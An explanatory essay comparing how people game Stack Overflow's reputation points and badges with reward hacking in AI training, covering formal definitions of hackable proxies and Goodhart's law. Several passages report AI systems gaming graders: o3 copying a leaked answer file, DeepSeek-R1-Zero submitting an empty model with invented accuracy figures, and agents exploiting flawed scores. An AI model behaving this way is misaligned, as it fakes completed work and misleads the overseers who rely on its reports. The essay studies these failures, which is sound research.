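# How people game points and badges, and what that predicts for reward hacking

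## How points, badges and trained rewards work

Gamification means adding points, badges, ranks or streaks to an activity that is not a game. Websites and apps use it to encourage behaviour their designers want, such as answering strangers' questions or practising a language daily. Some users then do whatever earns the award, whether or not it serves the designers' purpose. AI developers face a similar problem. They train many AI systems by scoring what the systems do and making high-scoring behaviour more likely, but sometimes the resulting system scores well without doing the job. Researchers call this reward hacking when the behaviour exploits a flaw in the scoring.

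### Reputation on Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers that opened in 2008, has one of the most closely studied point systems on the web. Users post questions and answers, which other users vote up or down. The asker can also mark one answer as accepted. Most votes and acceptances change a running total called reputation, which appears on each user's profile. The company describes reputation as "a rough measurement of how much the community trusts you" (quoted in Mazloomzadeh, Uddin and colleagues, 2021, *Reputation Gaming in Stack Overflow*).

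The values below come from Wang, German and colleagues (2021), in *Is reputation on Stack Overflow always a good indicator for users' expertise?*

| Event | Change in the user's reputation |
|---|---|
| Someone upvotes the user's question | +10 |
| Someone upvotes the user's answer | +10 |
| An asker accepts the user's answer | +15 |
| The user accepts an answer to their own question | +2 |
| Reviewers approve an edit the user suggested | +2 |
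| The user wins a bounty | + the bounty |
| The user links an established account on a sister site | +100 |
| Someone downvotes the user's question or answer | −2 |
| The user downvotes someone else's answer | −1 |
| The user offers a bounty | − the bounty |
| A post of the user's draws six spam or offensive flags | −100 |

Users with fewer than 2,000 points can propose changes to other people's posts, and two reviewers must generally approve a change before it takes effect, according to *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow* (Shanto, Asaduzzaman and colleagues, 2026). A bounty is a prize of 50 to 500 points for answering a question that has gone unanswered. The asker puts up the points from their own total and chooses who gets them.

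Stack Overflow has changed the value of a question upvote twice, which matters for reading older research. In March 2010 the company cut it from 10 to 5 to encourage the best possible answers, according to its post *Important Reputation Rule Changes* (2010). In November 2019 it restored the value to 10, and *We're Rewarding the Question Askers* (2019) explained that a good question also takes skill. *Good Question!* (Wachs, Röseler and colleagues, 2026) still gives the value as 10. Both changes applied retroactively, and the company expected the second to raise the totals of about 2.4 million people. A user's reputation could therefore rise considerably in November 2019 without any new activity.

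Data from between those dates therefore reflect different incentives. *Gender Differences in Participation and Reward on Stack Overflow* (2018) was done while the lower value applied, and it recalculated everyone's reputation at 10 points per question upvote a year before the company did the same. Wang and colleagues print the new value in their table, but their data date from March 2017 and their sums use the old value.

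Suppose a user starts the day with 1,920 points. An answer she wrote gets four upvotes (+40) and the asker accepts it (+15). A question of hers gets three upvotes and one downvote (+28), and she accepts one of the replies (+2). Reviewers approve two of her suggested edits (+4). She votes down an answer she thinks is wrong (-1). She gains 88 points in total, well under the site's daily cap, and ends the day with 2,008. Because she has passed 2,000, she can now edit other people's posts without review, but her edits no longer earn points. Under the 2018 rules, she would have gained 73 points for the same activity and ended the day seven points short of 2,000.

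### What the points buy

The right to edit freely is one of many privileges that users earn with points. Under the site's long-standing thresholds, users can vote to close other people's questions at 3,000 points, and at 10,000 they can see deleted posts and use some of the moderators' tools. The company has presented these thresholds as achievements since Stack Overflow's *Membership Has Its Privileges* (2010), which introduced automatic congratulations and a page showing the user's percentage progress towards each privilege. Reputation also has some value off the site, since programmers cite it to employers. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues see the link between points and privileges as the system's main danger, because it gives people a reason to cheat.

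Stack Overflow has recently opened some basic privileges to users with few or no points. Commenting used to require 50 points, but *A new look for comments* (Stack Overflow, 2025) announced that every registered user could comment. Ordinary voting required 15 points for an upvote and 125 for a downvote, but by the start of November 2025 the site had extended "free votes" to newcomers below those totals (Stack Overflow, 2025). Public chat rooms, which used to require 20 points, opened to all registered users in early 2026 (Stack Overflow, 2026). The company explained in *Community Products roadmap update, November 2025* (2025) that the thresholds had once been a practical defence against spam and bad actors but had come to keep newcomers out. A new user in 2026 has much less practical reason to earn the first 50 points than one in 2015 did. Most of the research on how people behave on the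 site predates these changes.

### Badges, leaderboards and streaks

Reputation can rise and fall, but a badge is permanent, and a user earns one by meeting a fixed condition, often a count of actions. Stack Overflow and its sister sites have more than 100 types of badge, in bronze, silver and gold, according to *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2020). To earn the Populist badge, a user must write the highest-scoring answer to a question, and it must score more than double an accepted answer that has a score above 10. Only 21 people earned it in February 2026, according to Stack Overflow (2026). A user can earn a badge for making a certain number of edits through persistence alone, but not Populist, which depends on how other people vote.

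A leaderboard ranks users against each other. *Social Big Data Analytics of Consumer Choices* (2017) describes Stack Overflow's leaderboard in the mid-2010s, which showed each user's reputation for the week, their rank the previous week, and the change since then. A streak counts consecutive days of activity and drops to zero after a missed day. Duolingo, a language-learning app, is the standard example. Joel Spolsky, who co-founded Stack Overflow, wrote in Joel on Software's *A Dusting of Gamification* (2018) that nobody would learn French just for Duolingo's points, but that someone already learning French might open the app every day to keep a streak going.

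An experiment found evidence of an effect of about that size. For 121 days in 2022, Wachs and colleagues picked new Stack Overflow questions at random and gave them one or two anonymous upvotes, leaving others as controls. The final sample had 22,856 users. The median user had 15 points, so one upvote raised that user's total by two-thirds. Within four weeks, 18.4 percent of the upvoted users had answered somebody else's question, compared with 16.3 percent of the controls, and 28.8 percent had asked another question, compared with 27.1 percent of the controls.

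It is not clear how much of this the points themselves caused. An upvote also signals approval, and it raises the question in the site's rankings, so more people see it and reply. Wachs and colleagues attribute a substantial share of the extra answering to this last effect. They also found that a second upvote, worth another 10 points, added nothing, so people were not responding in proportion to the score.

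### How training on a score works

Training changes an AI agent in response to its score, following a fixed rule. An AI agent is a program that chooses actions, such as moves in a game, commands to a robot arm, or the text and computer commands that a language model produces when it writes software. The agent's parameters, often billions of numbers, determine how probable each action is in each situation. Reinforcement learning, the usual method of training on a score, adjusts these parameters in a loop. The agent attempts a task, typically many times, and a grader gives each attempt a number, called the reward. The training program then changes the parameters so that attempts with above-average rewards become more probable and attempts with below-average rewards become less probable.

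In its simplest form the change after an attempt $a$ is

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $\pi_\theta(a)$ for the probability that the agent makes this attempt. $R$ is the attempt's reward, $b$ is the average reward, and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the step size. The last factor is the direction in parameter space that raises the attempt's probability fastest. The parameters move in that direction if $R$ is above average and in the opposite direction if it is below. Practical methods add refinements, such as limits on the size of each update, but the reward is the only term in the formula that carries any information about whether the attempt was good.

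For example, suppose a coding agent's honest attempts at a hard problem pass the tests 30 percent of the time. In one attempt out of 100, it happens to write a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs, which always passes. If a pass earns 1 and a fail earns 0, the average reward is 0.307. The shortcut beats that average by 0.693 every time, while honest attempts fall short of it by 0.007 on average. Training therefore makes the shortcut more common. Once it makes up half of all attempts, the average reward is 0.65 and honest attempts fall short by 0.35 on average. However, training on rewards cannot reinforce a shortcut that the agent never tries.

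A Stack Overflow user reads the rules, works out which actions earn points, and decides whether to take them. A training program instead uses the score to alter the agent directly, so the agent need not represent the score at all, although a language model may well infer how a grader will mark its work. The altered behaviour stays in place after the scoring stops.

### Three common graders

The oldest kind of grader is a programmed score, a formula someone writes by hand, such as one that counts points in a video game or measures how far a simulated robot walks. It is consistent and takes little effort to run, and it works where the designer can define success in terms of measurements.

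Nobody has a formula for how helpful or well written a reply is, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to grade these qualities. They show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and fit the model to their choices. The model gives each answer a number $r$, so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is close to $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$. That probability is 50 percent when the two numbers are equal and about 88 percent when A's is higher by 2. The reward model can grade far more answers than people could read.

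For software, the grader is often a test suite, a set of automatic checks that run the program and compare what it does with what it should do. A grader for math can similarly compare an answer with a known solution.

Stack Overflow has rough equivalents of the rewards used to train AI models. A counter that triggers a badge after a set number of edits is a programmed score, and voters play the role of the people who compare a model's answers. An asker who runs the suggested code before accepting it is running a small test. However, voters can notice a trick and change their minds about it within a week, while a reward model's scoring stays the same until its developers retrain it.

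### Proxy and goal

Each of these graders measures a proxy for the designer's goal. The goal might be useful answers or working code, and the proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for it, such as upvotes or passed tests. A proxy is useful because it usually rises and falls with the goal. Problems start when it is possible to raise the proxy in ways that don't help the goal or that harm it, a condition theorists have since defined exactly.

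Reputation can be a poor measure of expertise even when nobody cheats. Wang and colleagues examined 93,053 users with at least 1,000 points and found that 13.8 percent had earned most of their reputation from upvotes on questions they had asked, which is weak evidence of expertise. One user with 1,926 points had asked three questions and answered one, and 92 percent of the total came from a single question. The share of such users would be higher under the present rules, because anyone who got more than a third of their points from question upvotes then would get more than half from them now. Reputation is still a useful proxy, since Wang and colleagues also found that the proportion of points from answers rises with reputation up to about 40,000, so a very high total tends to mean many upvoted answers.

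Gaming is the deliberate version, and bounties are an example. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues read 1,697 posts from the forums where users discuss the site itself, and found complaints that some people offer a bounty to attract upvotes to their own question, with little interest in the answers. These are users' reports, so they establish that the trick exists but are weak evidence of how common it is. The asker gives up at least 50 points to offer a bounty. When the complaints appeared, a question upvote earned 5 points, so the asker needed more than ten extra upvotes to come out ahead. Six have been enough since November 2019, when the company raised the reward for question upvotes to honour people who ask good questions.

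An agent can end up in the same position without deliberating. In 2017, Ivaylo Popov and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described training a simulated robot arm to stack a red toy brick on a blue one. One version of their programmed score depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face, a sensible measure because that face sits one brick's height above the table when the brick is stacked. The arm learned to turn the red brick upside down instead, which puts the bottom face at the same height and is much easier than stacking.

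## What counts as gaming, and when two cases are alike

An asker who offers a bounty to collect upvotes and a robot arm that turns a brick upside down both earn a reward without producing what the designer wanted. Gaming here means raising the proxy, the measure that earns the reward, in a way that does not serve the goal or that harms it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, draw a similar distinction within Goodhart's law, usually put as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". They call the law weak when pushing a measure too far does nothing for the goal, and strong when it damages the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on how the measure's errors are distributed, and the dangerous measures are those with a small chance of being wrong by a huge amount.

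A lot of behaviour looks like gaming but isn't. A user who makes a hundred careful edits to win a badge isn't gaming, even if she cares only about the badge, because the edits improve the posts as well as raising her count. A user who breaks the rules by posting insults isn't gaming either, because he earns nothing for it. An agent that tries to crash its grader and gets no credit has attempted gaming but failed. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 language models on multi-step computer tasks that offered shortcuts, and logged attempts to crash the grader as exploits even though they scored zero. That makes sense in a safety test, where the attempt is worth knowing about.

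### Effort spent gaming and effort spent improving

The most important exclusion is real improvement that also raises the score. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, argue that earlier computer science tended to treat every effort to raise a score as undesirable, when much of it is what the evaluator hoped for. In their model a person divides a fixed amount of effort among several actions. The evaluator cannot see the effort, only some measurable results, called features:

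$$F_i = f_i\Big(\sum_j \alpha_{ji}\,x_j\Big)$$

Here $x_j$ is the effort spent on action $j$, $\alpha_{ji}$ is how strongly that action raises feature $i$, and $f_i$ is an increasing function that may have diminishing returns. The evaluator turns the features into a score and decides which actions are worth encouraging. Whether an action counts as gaming or improvement therefore depends on what the evaluator wants.

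In their example, a teacher sees a test mark and a homework mark. A student can study, cheat on the test, or copy the homework. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 units to each mark, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test mark, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework mark. If only the test counts, the student gains most by cheating. If both marks count equally and returns are constant, an hour of studying brings 4 units and an hour of cheating or copying brings 3, so the student studies.

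Now suppose studying adds only 1 unit to each. The student can replace an hour of studying with 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, get the same marks, and have 20 minutes to spare. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that when a swap like this exists, no grading scheme that rewards higher marks will get the student to study at all. Whether people game a score depends heavily on how much each activity raises it in a given time, and less on their character than one might think.

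Whether people game a system may also depend on how close they are to a reward. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models people who can choose between improvement, which is harder but certain to work, and manipulation, which is easier but may fail. In the model, those close to the threshold choose manipulation. If real users behave as the model predicts, someone 20 points short of a privilege is more likely to game the system than someone 500 points short.

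Improvement also tends to last. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) describes Harris and colleagues' version of Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, which has several rounds of scoring. Improvement carries over from one round to the next, and gaming does not. Checking whether a gain lasts works well for telling a student who learned the material from one who copied it, but less well for a trained agent, because training writes exploits into the parameters and they persist too. Closing the loophole and scoring the work again works for both.

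### Hard cases

An expert who answers questions well within two minutes collects points quickly, but she is not gaming, because askers get good answers quickly too. That judgment could change if her answers were worse because she rushed them.

The bare definition seems wrong about a learner who repeats easy lessons for pleasure. Suppose her points rise and she learns nothing new. The definition counts her as gaming, but she would do the same lessons if the app awarded no points. It helps to add the condition that the behaviour happens because it scores. A person meets this condition if she would do less of it without the award. An agent meets it if training on the score made the behaviour more common, or if the agent worked out how the grader would mark its work and acted on that. Neither version requires knowing what the agent intended. With this condition, the learner is not gaming, though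 her points are still a poor measure of her French. Another learner who repeats the same lessons to hold her place on a leaderboard is gaming, even though the app's records of the two might be identical.

An agent can game a task and still give the right answer. Thaman gave agents a 50-megabyte log and asked for the entries that met certain conditions, which takes about eight steps to do honestly. In one run, OpenAI's model o3 found the grader's answer file and copied from it, finishing in two steps. The list was correct. Thaman scores correctness and exploitation separately, so the run was recorded as both a success and an exploit. If the goal is an agent that can search logs, this is gaming, because a real log comes with no answer file. If someone only wanted this one list, it is harder to say what they lost.

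Agents can also do the right thing by mistake, which is neither gaming nor good judgement. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) placed language models in small grid worlds with two scores, an observed reward and a hidden one that measures what the designers wanted. In one world, the agent is supposed to let itself be interrupted. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking averaged a near-maximal hidden reward of 41.27 there, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an object to pick up and walked straight into it.

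Their boat race is harder to classify. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini ended up stepping back and forth between two cells, collecting the reward for one arrow tile over and over instead of going round the track. Çağatan and Zhao present this as reward hacking, but looping seems to have earned less than racing would have. GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 9.43 in this world, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps, averaged 24.07, though those averages cover all the runs and not just the loops. The prompts also didn't state the goal of the race. When Çağatan and Zhao told a third model to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9.06 to 21.96, so some of the failure came from not knowing the task.

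The loop raised the proxy compared with standing still, but probably not compared with racing. So we can only judge whether a behaviour is gaming by comparing it with another behaviour.

### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, build this comparison into a formal definition. They use the standard term policy for a complete way of behaving, which gives the probability of every action in every situation. Write $J_P(\pi)$ for the proxy's expected total under policy $\pi$, and $J_G(\pi)$ for the goal's. The proxy is hackable if the available policies include some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

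$$J_P(\pi') > J_P(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_G(\pi') < J_G(\pi)$$

This means that some change of behaviour raises the proxy's expected value and lowers the goal's. If no change does both, raising the proxy's expected value can never lower the goal's.

They illustrate this with a cleaning robot. Suppose a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen are each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms. But leaving something out of a proxy is sometimes harmless. If the robot earns 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, there is no such reversal, even though the proxy ignores the kitchen.

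This robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but trained agents usually act with probabilities. For the set of all such policies, Skalse and colleagues prove a much stricter result. A proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the goal does, except in trivial cases where the proxy or the goal gives every policy the same value. This follows from the form of a policy's expected total, which is $\sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$, where $R(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in situation $s$ and $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is how often the policy takes that action there, with later occasions counting for less. The total is linear in these frequencies, so each reward has a fixed direction of increase in the space of frequencies. If the proxy and the goal have different directions, some small step raises the proxy's total and lowers the goal's, and an agent that can adjust its probabilities freely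 can take that step.

Real proxies rarely match their goals this closely. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* attributes this to the limited time, information and money people have for constructing a proxy. For example, journal editors would like to know whether a study will replicate before they accept it, but nobody has that information when they have to decide.

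### An hour on Stack Overflow

Suppose a user with well under 2,000 points has an hour to spend. She can write one careful answer or make twenty trivial edits at 2 points each. If a careful answer gets two upvotes and an acceptance on average, it earns 35 points. If reviewers approve all the edits, they earn 40. Suppose also that the answer is worth 10 units to readers and the edits are worth 1 unit altogether. Switching from answering to editing then raises the proxy by 5 and lowers the goal by 9, so the proxy is hackable.

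Raising the reward for an answer to, say, 45 points would correct the ranking, with answering first, editing second and doing nothing last. But the user can also mix these options.

| What she does with each free hour | Average points | Average value to readers |
|---|---|---|
| Writes one careful answer | 45 | 10 |
| Makes twenty trivial edits | 40 | 1 |
| Flips a coin: an answer or nothing | 22.5 | 5 |
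| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

Moving from the coin flip to constant editing raises her points from 22.5 to 40 but lowers the value to readers from 5 to 1, so the proxy is still hackable. To get rid of every such reversal, the points would need the same ten-to-one ratio as the values. Twenty edits would then have to earn exactly 4.5 points, or less than a quarter of a point each, and no site knows the value of its users' work that precisely.

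Restricting the set of policies to a finite list can make a proxy safe. If the user had to choose between an answer, twenty edits and nothing, and couldn't mix them, the site could stop giving points for edits. Editing and doing nothing would then earn the same points, but the points would never reverse the right order. A safe proxy that differs from the goal only by creating ties like this isn't always available. Skalse and colleagues give a theorem that any finite list allows some safe proxy that neither matches the goal's ranking exactly nor gives every policy the same value. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem, which fails when the policies' frequencies all lie on one line. Any two policies lie on a line, so if answering and editing were the only options, the site would have to rank them correctly or give both the same points.

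Excluding bad or erratic policies does not help. Skalse and colleagues show that the same impossibility holds for the set of all nearly optimal policies and for the set of all nearly deterministic ones, because each set still contains policies that can be adjusted slightly in any direction without leaving it.

Calling a proxy hackable means only that it could go wrong. Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts reversals that training would never find. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes will not discover how to solve climate change. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that we can't infer from a proxy's hackability whether the policy that training produces is good or bad.

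Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, also find the definition too restrictive, and they propose one that uses ordinary behaviour as a baseline. A reasonable proxy must correlate with the goal under ordinary behaviour, and reward hacking occurs when an agent optimised for the proxy does worse on the goal than the baseline. In their traffic simulator, the goal was to keep total commuting time low and the proxy was average speed, which correlate when people drive normally. Self-driving cars trained on speed alone learned to block the on-ramps, which kept the highway moving but left other drivers stranded. The score on the goal fell from about −2,280 under normal driving to −57,380, roughly 25 times worse.

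The baseline matters for people too. A user who makes twenty trivial edits leaves readers worse off if she would otherwise have written a good answer, but very slightly better off if she would have watched television. In either case, the edits also use up about forty reviews by other users. Gaming is a wider category than reward hacking in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense, because it includes useless behaviour that does no damage. Their baseline is still better for judging how much harm an exploit does, while Skalse and colleagues' definition is better for finding where an exploit is possible.

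### The variants of Goodhart's law

Neither definition explains how a proxy and its goal come apart. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms:

- **Regressional.** The proxy equals the goal plus noise, so picking the highest scores also picks the luckiest. The Stack Overflow user who owed nearly all their points to one question may be an example.
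- **Extremal.** The proxy tracks the goal over the usual range and stops doing so at extreme values, as average speed did in the traffic simulator.
- **Causal.** Someone raises the proxy by a route that bypasses the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the case of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better.
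- **Adversarial.** Someone with different aims exploits the proxy. This includes the cobra effect, named after a story about colonial India, where the British supposedly paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to kill.

The regressional variant is of little use for studying gaming, because it can occur without anyone doing anything. The essay *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* doubts that the original law was about this variant at all, and also objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be useful. Both objections are fair. The "adversarial" label identifies who breaks the proxy but not how, so it would group a vote ring with a trivial edit.

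Most gaming of points and badges fits Manheim and Garrabrant's version of the cobra effect, in which a designer rewards a metric and the agent finds another way to raise it that the designer had ignored. People paid for dead cobras can breed them, and an agent rewarded for the height of a brick's bottom face can turn the brick over. The extremal variant of Goodhart's law is useful for learned graders such as reward models, which can fail simply because training pushes the agent beyond the kinds of answers that people compared.

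In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* judged the models in its experiments too weak for adversarial strategies. Current agents are capable of them. Thaman describes a run in which DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning, had to build and evaluate a prediction model. It read the script that would check its submission, inferred that the script never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures. The script accepted the submission, and Thaman caught the fabrication only by recomputing the results on hidden data.

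### The test for a counterpart

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2023) points out that similar proxy failures occur in economics, academia, machine learning and ecology, and that it is unclear whether they share a mechanism or only look alike. Nearly every proxy is hackable, so the fact that a user and an agent both exploit one is weak evidence that the two cases are alike. Four questions give a stricter comparison.

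1. **What does the grader see?** It might be a count, a vote, a finished file or the whole process. An exploit has to work through whatever is visible.
2. **Which gap does the exploit use?** *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flaws in the reward itself from bugs and omissions in the environment, which need different repairs, while conceding that the boundary is fuzzy. Thaman's six categories are finer and include copying leaked answers, tampering with the grader and skipping required steps. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations fail, warns against pooling such mechanisms into a single rate of reward hacking.
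3. **What does the exploit need?** Some exploits need rivals to beat, some need accomplices, some need access to the grader, and some need nothing but time.
4. **What limits it?** The limit might be effort, a cap on points, the risk of getting caught, or the designers' closing the gap.

An agent behaviour is a full counterpart of a human strategy if all four answers match in substance. It is a partial counterpart if the gap is the same but the needs or limits differ enough that a remedy for one might fail on the other. If the gap differs, or nobody has observed an agent behaving that way, the strategy counts as having no counterpart, however plausible the behaviour sounds.

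A full counterpart need not share the human strategy's motive. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) similarly uses theories of crime to generate hypotheses about reward hacking, without claiming that machines are offenders.

Kleinberg and Raghavan mention job applicants who memorise answers to interview questions they found online. Thaman's categories include agents that hard-code the answers to the tests they can see. These cases are full counterparts because both evaluations use answers to a fixed set of questions to measure general ability, both exploits require knowing the questions in advance, and fresh questions defeat both. A student who copies homework and the o3 run that copied the answer file are only partial counterparts. Both involve the same gap between what is graded and what is wanted, and both require a source of answers, but fear of punishment restrains many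 students, while o3's instructions mentioned no penalty. Removing the file stopped the copying, and the same agent then did the search honestly.

The bounty and brick cases are similar but not equivalent. An asker offers a bounty to put a question in front of more voters, who still judge it for themselves. The arm changes the quantity that the formula measures, with no voters involved.

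## Working up to a badge and then stopping

A badge for a fixed number of actions gives users a target. Stack Overflow shows them how many votes or edits they have made and how many more they need. Some users speed up as they get close and slow down once they have the badge, a pattern researchers call steering.

### A model of steering

Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2013), in *Steering User Behavior with Badges*, modelled what a user who values a badge would do to get it. The user repeatedly picks an action, such as asking a question, answering one or voting. One of the options is everything the user might do away from the site, so the model covers both spending more time there and spending it differently. Each user has a preferred mix of actions, $p$, which gives the probability of each action when no badge is at stake. To reach a badge sooner, the user can choose a different mix,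 $x$. If $a$ records how many actions of each type the user has taken so far, the user's utility is

$$U(x_a)=\sum_b I_b(a)\,V_b\;+\;\theta\sum_i x_a^i\,U(x_{a+e_i})\;-\;g(x_a,p)$$

The first term is the value of the badges the user already holds. $I_b(a)$ is 1 if the user has earned badge $b$ and 0 otherwise, and $V_b$ is the value of holding that badge at each step. The second term is the value of future steps. With probability $x_a^i$, the user takes action $i$, which adds one to that action's count (written $a+e_i$), and continues from there. The factor $\theta$ is the probability that the user stays on the site for another step, so a distant badge is worth less than a near one. The last term is the penalty for departing from the preferred mix, for which Anderson and colleagues use the squared distance between $x$ and $p$.

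Once a user has earned every badge, departing from $p$ brings no benefit, so her best choice is $x=p$. Working backwards from there gives the rest of the solution. Suppose there are only two kinds of action, voting and everything else. A user would naturally spend one action in ten voting, has a 1 percent chance of leaving for good after each action, and values the badge at 0.1 per step. Her best plan is to vote 15 percent of the time with 20 votes to go, 19 percent with ten to go, and 24 percent with one to go. After she earns the badge, she returns to 10 percent.

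Anderson and colleagues compared these predictions with Stack Overflow's records from July 2008 to December 2010. They studied two badges: Civic Duty, which takes 300 votes, and Electorate, which takes 600 votes on questions and requires that questions make up a minimum share of a user's votes. For each badge, they aligned users' activity by the day of the award, including only users who had been active for at least 60 days before and after it. Votes that counted towards the badge rose substantially as that day approached, then fell almost immediately to near their earlier level. Before the Electorate badge, votes on answers also fell, which suggests that users were shifting effort from voting on answers to voting on questions. Users asked and answered questions at a fairly steady rate.

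### The phantom bump

Part of that pattern would appear even if nobody cared about badges. Suppose a user votes on one day in five, at random, and casts ten votes each time, for an average of two a day. She earns the badge with her 600th vote, which has to come on a day when she votes, so she casts ten votes that day. If we line up a thousand users like her by award day and chart their average votes, the chart shows two a day for weeks, a jump to ten on the award day, and then two a day again, even though none of them changed their behaviour.

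Hoernle, Kehne and colleagues (2020), in *The Phantom Steering Effect in Q&A Websites*, proved a general version of this. If a user's daily counts are independent draws from one distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then for a large badge threshold the expected count on the award day approaches

$$\mu+\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

In the proof, a user earns the badge on a day with $k$ votes if their total at the start of that day was one of the $k$ numbers just below the threshold. Over a long period the total is about equally likely to land on any of these numbers, so a day with twenty votes is twice as likely to be the award day as a day with ten. Weighting each day by its vote count gives an average of $E[k^2]/E[k]$ votes on the award day, which equals the expression above. For the user who votes one day in five, $\mu$ is 2 and $\sigma^2$ is 16, so the formula gives 10. If half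 her voting days had 5 votes and half had 15, it would give 12.5, more than the 10 she casts on an average voting day.

If a user's votes on different days are independent, the artefact raises the vote count only on the award day. Real users probably vote in bursts, which would raise the count on neighbouring days too, but with a steady habit the rise would be the same before and after the award. A long climb in voting followed by a lower level therefore needs another explanation, such as steering or a loss of interest.

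### Who steers

Hoernle and colleagues tried to separate real steering from phantom steering by examining 6,916 users who earned the Electorate badge between January 2017 and April 2019, using data from the five weeks before and after each award. Voting earns the voter no reputation, so the point system was less likely to distort the results. Their statistical model gives each user a usual voting rate and adds a shared curve of speeding up and slowing down, which each user can follow strongly, weakly or not at all. It fitted held-out users better than either a model in which everyone followed the curve equally or one in which nobody did.

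Hoernle and colleagues found that 41.8 percent of the users hardly responded to the badge and 20.9 percent steered strongly toward it. At the peak, the strong steerers cast about 15 more question votes a day than usual. After they earned the badge, their voting fell close to zero, whereas Anderson and colleagues' model predicts a return to the usual rate. The remaining 37 percent fitted neither description well, and Hoernle and colleagues concede that a single curve is too simple to describe this group. They also surveyed 70 Stack Overflow users, and 24 percent chose badges as a reason for taking part. People may underreport a motive that sounds petty, but this share is close to the 20.9 percent that Hoernle and colleagues' model classed as strong steerers.

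*One Size Does Not Fit All* tests whether any of the bump is real. It lines users up by the day they reached 590, 600 or 610 votes. The phantom effect doesn't depend on a badge, so it should look much the same at all three counts. But the bump at 610 was much lower, and the decline began well before users got there. We would expect this if many people eased off after 600.

The same study grouped editors by how often and how intensively they worked. After the silver badge for 80 edits, the least active group returned to its earlier rate of editing, while the most active group kept up its higher rate for weeks. Using Hoernle and colleagues' method, the study estimated that the badge influenced about 38 percent of medium-activity users but only about 12 percent of high-activity users, who often reach a threshold through edits they would have made anyway.

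It also reports that users who went on to win the gold badge, for 500 edits, mostly became more active after silver and then less active after gold. The silver badge may have sparked an interest in badges, but looking only at gold winners guarantees a busy period after silver, because they needed hundreds more edits to win gold. This selection effect doesn't explain the drop after gold as easily.

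A badge's launch date gives a cleaner comparison because it doesn't depend on how active any particular user was that day. *Gamifying with badges* (Bornfeld and Rafaeli, 2017) examined 22 badge launches on three large Stack Exchange sites and found that most had the desired effect. So badges do change behaviour, even though the average chart exaggerates how many people they change. Removing an award, as GitHub did with its streak counter, allows the same kind of comparison.

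### When steering is gaming

Badges are usually meant to steer users. Anderson and colleagues worked out where designers should set the threshold for a badge to have the most effect. In one simulation, a user who would have taken about 5 of the desired actions before leaving if there were no badge took the most when the badge required 75. Extra votes that a user casts honestly still help the site, even if she stops voting once she has the badge.

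Upvoting a hundred questions without reading them is gaming, because it raises the user's vote count and adds noise to the site's rankings. Anderson and colleagues found that users' votes on questions were significantly more positive before they received the Electorate badge than after. This is consistent with careless upvoting, but it doesn't show that the questions deserved fewer upvotes. Careless upvoting is also very different from a ring of accounts voting for one another to get a badge.

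A badge can also disappoint its designers without anyone gaming it. Suppose a user normally casts two votes a day, casts twelve a day for 20 days to reach the badge, and then stops. She has cast 200 more votes than usual, but after 100 days without voting, her total is the same as it would have been without the badge. Five weeks of data after the award is too little to tell whether the strong steerers cast more votes overall or just cast them earlier.

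The evidence of lower quality is stronger for edits. *How Do Users Revise Answers on Technical Q&A Websites?* (Wang, Chen and Hassan, 2018) studied 3.9 million revisions to Stack Overflow answers. Three badges reward users for revising 80 posts, 500 posts, or 100 posts that had been inactive for six months, regardless of the quality of the revisions. Users with enough reputation to skip review made 91 percent of the revisions.

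On days when users won one of these badges, they made a median of 4, 11 or 10 revisions respectively, compared with 1 on other days when they revised anything. The phantom effect could produce most of this increase. Badge-holders averaged 3.0 revisions on days when they made any, with a variance of 27. With those figures, Hoernle and colleagues' formula gives an expected 12 revisions on the award day without any steering. This estimate is rough and probably too high, because it treats all badge-holders as alike, and it is a mean, whereas the study reports medians. Still, the busy award days are weak evidence that users were chasing badges.

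The study also found that a quarter of badge-holders never revised an answer again after earning their first revision badge. Some of them would have left anyway, so a fair comparison would need to show how many people stop for good after, say, 70 revisions.

What people did on busy days is more informative.

| | Days with few revisions | Days with many revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Share that changed only text, not code | 35.5% (under 10 a day) | 82.5% (100 or more) |
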